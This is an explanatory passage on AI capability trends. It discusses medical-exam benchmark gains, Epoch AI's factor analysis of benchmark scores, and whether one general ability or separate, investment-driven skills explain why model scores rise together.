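A higher human score delays when models reach human level, even if one general ability drives all progress. The best score on the American medical licensing questions rose from 38.1% to 90.2% in 26 months. If capability grew steadily, models would have taken about 14 months to get from the pass mark of 60% to the experts' 87%. Under the threshold law, with models tripling in size every year, a domain's facts would have to be about five times rarer to cause the same delay. For well-documented professions, differences in the human standard probably matter at least as much as differences in data share.

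Investment is the hardest of these to separate from data share, because developers can increase a domain's share when they decide that it matters. In Epoch AI's analysis of benchmarks, the next component after general ability separated out models that were good at agentic tasks but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude, which fits Anthropic's focus on coding agents. If a single underlying ability determined performance in every domain, that focus should have improved Claude's mathematics just as much. However, the component was only borderline significant, and Epoch AI doesn't treat it as strong evidence.

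Epoch AI describes two possible reasons why scores rise together. In the "deep" world, models have one ability, and improving it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, skills are separate, but customers want all of them, so developers pay to improve them all at once. The two worlds would produce nearly identical benchmark scores.

The deep and contingent worlds would differ in domains that nobody pays to improve, such as ferret medicine. In the deep world, each new model should be better at ferret medicine, at least where it depends on reasoning, while in the contingent world models should barely improve at it until someone invests in it.

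Epoch AI suggests testing this with a task so unusual that models are unlikely to have trained on anything like it. If scores on that task rose with general ability, the result would favour the deep explanation. Such a task is hard to choose because outsiders don't know what the leading models have trained on.
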